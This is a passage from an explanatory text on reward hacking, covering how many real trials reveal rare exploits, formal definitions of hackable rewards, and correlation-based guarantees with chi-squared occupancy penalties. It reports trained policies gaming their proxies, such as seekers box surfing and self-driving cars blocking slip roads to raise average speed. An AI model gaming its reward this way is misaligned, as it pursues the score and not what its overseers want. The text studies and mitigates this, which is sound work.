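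Repeated trials reduce random error. If one trial of a policy has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of nine trials has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average of 900 has 0.01. The highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good policies would then be overestimated by about 0.32 with nine trials per policy, or 0.03 with 900.

Systematic error does not shrink this way, because it affects a whole family of behaviours in the same direction. In the table of three policies, E's score for the new exploit is too high because its data contain nothing similar. Another thousand trials of the honest policy would not change that error, but a few trials of the exploit would reveal most of it.

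An estimate that stays the same when researchers refit it to different samples may still be biased in this way. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an estimator whose mean squared error goes to zero as the data grow, yet it still overstates the value of the decisions based on it by at least a fixed amount. Refitting it to different parts of the data would produce the same bias each time. The reward model ensembles also showed that agreement between models does not prove they are accurate.

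New real trials of the selected policy that were not used to select it can correct both kinds of error in its predicted performance, but they cannot correct a wrong measure, such as heart reactions used to measure helpfulness.

### How many trials it takes to see an exploit

If an exploit makes up a share p of all behaviours, the probability that n independent random trials include it at least once is

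1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1%, this reaches 95% at n = 299. A useful approximation for rare exploits is n ≈ 3/p. The formula also gives the rarest exploit that a set of trials can be relied on to include:

| Random trials | Smallest share of behaviours seen with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The maze robot averaged about six real trials per run, the damaged six-legged robot had 25, and each repertoire of gaits had 60. The researchers chose these trials for variety rather than at random. Variety should reveal common kinds of failure sooner, but ten trials can't cover many kinds, however well they are chosen.

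A model may also need more than one example to learn from. If an exploit occurs in 1% of trials, it takes roughly 900 random trials to have the same 95% probability of seeing it at least five times.

A large data set may contain less independent evidence than its size suggests. The reward model in *SWE-RM* learned from about 100,000 coding attempts, but they came from only about 170 repositories. If a flaw occurs in 1% of all repositories, the chance that none of 170 randomly chosen ones has it is 0.99¹⁷⁰, or 18%. Collecting more attempts from the same repositories would not reduce that chance.

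The optimiser has far more chances to find an exploit in simulation than there are real trials to reveal it. One run of the quadruped's search, for instance, used about 8,000 simulated evaluations and ten real ones. If one in a thousand behaviours were an exploit, 8,000 random draws would contain about eight examples, but ten real trials would have only a 1% chance of including any. The search also keeps high-scoring behaviours and varies them, so one example in simulation can be enough for the exploit to spread through the population.

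### Exploits that appear only during training

Data gathered before training come from earlier policies. Suppose an exploit requires five specific actions in a row, and an untrained policy has a 10% chance of taking each. The sequence occurs on average once in 100,000 attempts, so a data set would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of including it. If training raises the chance of each action to 90%, the exploit occurs in 59% of attempts, and four attempts would be enough for the same 95% chance.

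In the hide-and-seek experiment, the environment allowed box surfing from the start, but the seekers learned to ride boxes only after 380 million rounds. Even a data set of the first few million rounds would probably have contained nothing that looked like this exploit.

Collecting real data repeatedly during training addresses this problem. Suppose an engineer can run 60 real trials. If the engineer runs them all before training, the chance that any of them includes the exploit in this example is 0.06%. If the engineer instead runs six rounds of ten during training, a round held after the policy has learned the exploit will almost certainly reveal it.

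Small rounds can miss problems, because ten trials reliably reveal only those that affect at least 26% of the current policy's behaviour. A chatbot that mistreats 2% of its users would pass ten random checks 82% of the time. Even 100 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Each update to the estimate also changes which behaviours it overrates, so the search may then find a different exploit that takes another round to detect.

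Collecting data repeatedly takes time and exposes real equipment or people to the policy under test. A robot may damage itself, and a chatbot's users may receive bad advice before their reactions can correct the model. The risk is lowest when failures are quick to notice and easy to undo, as with many code edits at Cursor, and much higher when the harm appears months later or falls on a few people.

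### When a reward function is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues asked when an imperfect reward is completely safe to optimise. They call a training score S and a true objective R hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

S(π) < S(π′) but R(π) > R(π′)

A change from π to π′ would then look like progress but make things worse. If no such pair exists, S and R are unhackable.

One published example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A reward of 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of which rooms to clean. A reward of 1 point for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms.

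The first reward stops being safe once the robot can also choose at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom on nine days out of ten, earns an average of 0.9 points and is worth 1.9 to the owner. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 point and is worth 1, so the worse policy earns the higher reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every random policy is allowed, S and R are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's total reward is a sum, over all situations and actions, of how often each occurs times its reward. Suppose S gives a reward of 1 for cleaning either an attic or a bedroom, while R gives 2 for an attic and 1 for a bedroom. A random policy can replace one attic cleaning with an average of 1.5 bedroom cleanings, which raises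 S by 0.5 and lowers R by 0.5.

The problem remains even if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because small exchanges are still possible. Unhackable rewards exist for finite sets of policies, but they are little help in practice because an engineer would have to find one without knowing R.

The result also applies to learned rewards, which Skalse and colleagues conclude are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting, then validating the policies before deployment. But they accept that their definition may be too strict. As with the definition of an exploitable world model, a single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if the pair is harmless or unlikely to be found. The definition also counts policies with a low training score and high real value, which optimisation is unlikely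 to reach. Showing that a reward is hackable therefore establishes that a failure is possible, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### A correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning. The training score is a reasonable proxy if its rewards have a positive correlation r with the true rewards across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

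In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. With ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. A policy trained to maximise average speed makes the self-driving cars block the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the slip roads are stuck. The correlation between higher speed and shorter journeys held only for the kind of driving in which it was observed.

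Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee. Let μ(s, a) be the share of time that the new policy spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps discounted, and let μ₀(s, a) be the same for the reference policy π₀. These shares are called occupancies. The difference between them is

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀, summed over all situations and actions

If S and R are average rewards per step, and σ_S and σ_R are the standard deviations of those rewards under the reference policy, then

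[R(π) − R(π₀)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) ( [S(π) − S(π₀)] / σ_S − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

The proof uses the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the reference policy, this part averages zero and has a variance of 1 − r² in standardised units. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far its average can move when the occupancies change. A policy is guaranteed to be a real improvement if its gain in S exceeds that limit.

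Suppose r = 0.6 and a new policy spends 5% of its time in a situation where the reference policy spends 1%. Then √χ² is about 0.4, and a gain in S of more than 0.32 standard deviations guarantees a real improvement. The gain must be much larger if the situation is rarer under the reference policy. If the reference policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, √χ² is about 5 and the gain must exceed about 4 standard deviations.

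The guarantee leads to the objective

S(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_S √(1 − r²)

The χ² penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. It compares how often each situation and action occurs, whereas the KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at every step was a small change in actions but eventually led to very different blood glucose levels. The χ² penalty also grows much faster for unusual behaviour. If a behaviour is 1,000 times more common than under the reference policy, the log ratio used in KL divergence is only 6.9, while the ratio used in χ² is 1,000. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations and actions together, so only the second difference remains.

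The table below gives the median true return over five training runs at the best of several penalty strengths. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
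| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone led to hacking in all five tasks. The χ² penalty prevented it, but the benefit varied widely between tasks. In glucose control, the penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in pandemic response it closed only 11%. For chatbot answers, where a larger reward model was used as the true reward, the χ² and KL penalties differed little.

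Laidlaw and colleagues prove that sometimes no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero, even though a better policy exists, scores higher on the proxy and stays within situations the reference policy visits. In these cases, the penalty prevents hacking but doesn't lead to an improvement. The theorem also excludes any policy that enters a situation the reference policy never visits, so the guarantee doesn't cover useful behaviour discovered there.

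*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Under its assumptions, it proves that a proxy repaired with feedback is no longer hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because the policy that maximises the repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which would be unknown in practice. They also found that the network estimating the occupancy ratio was undertrained, so some policies still entered situations that the reference policy never visited. Training the network more greatly reduced such visits.

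Liu and colleagues' own method maximises the policy's return under the worst of all possible true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. In five tasks, its worst-case returns were better than the earlier method's, and its true returns were similar. The better worst-case returns are less surprising because the method was trained to maximise them. Liu and colleagues had to assume a value for r, and they say there is no principled way to choose the best one. Where the reference policy never goes, the worst possible reward has no lower limit, because the correlation doesn't constrain it there.
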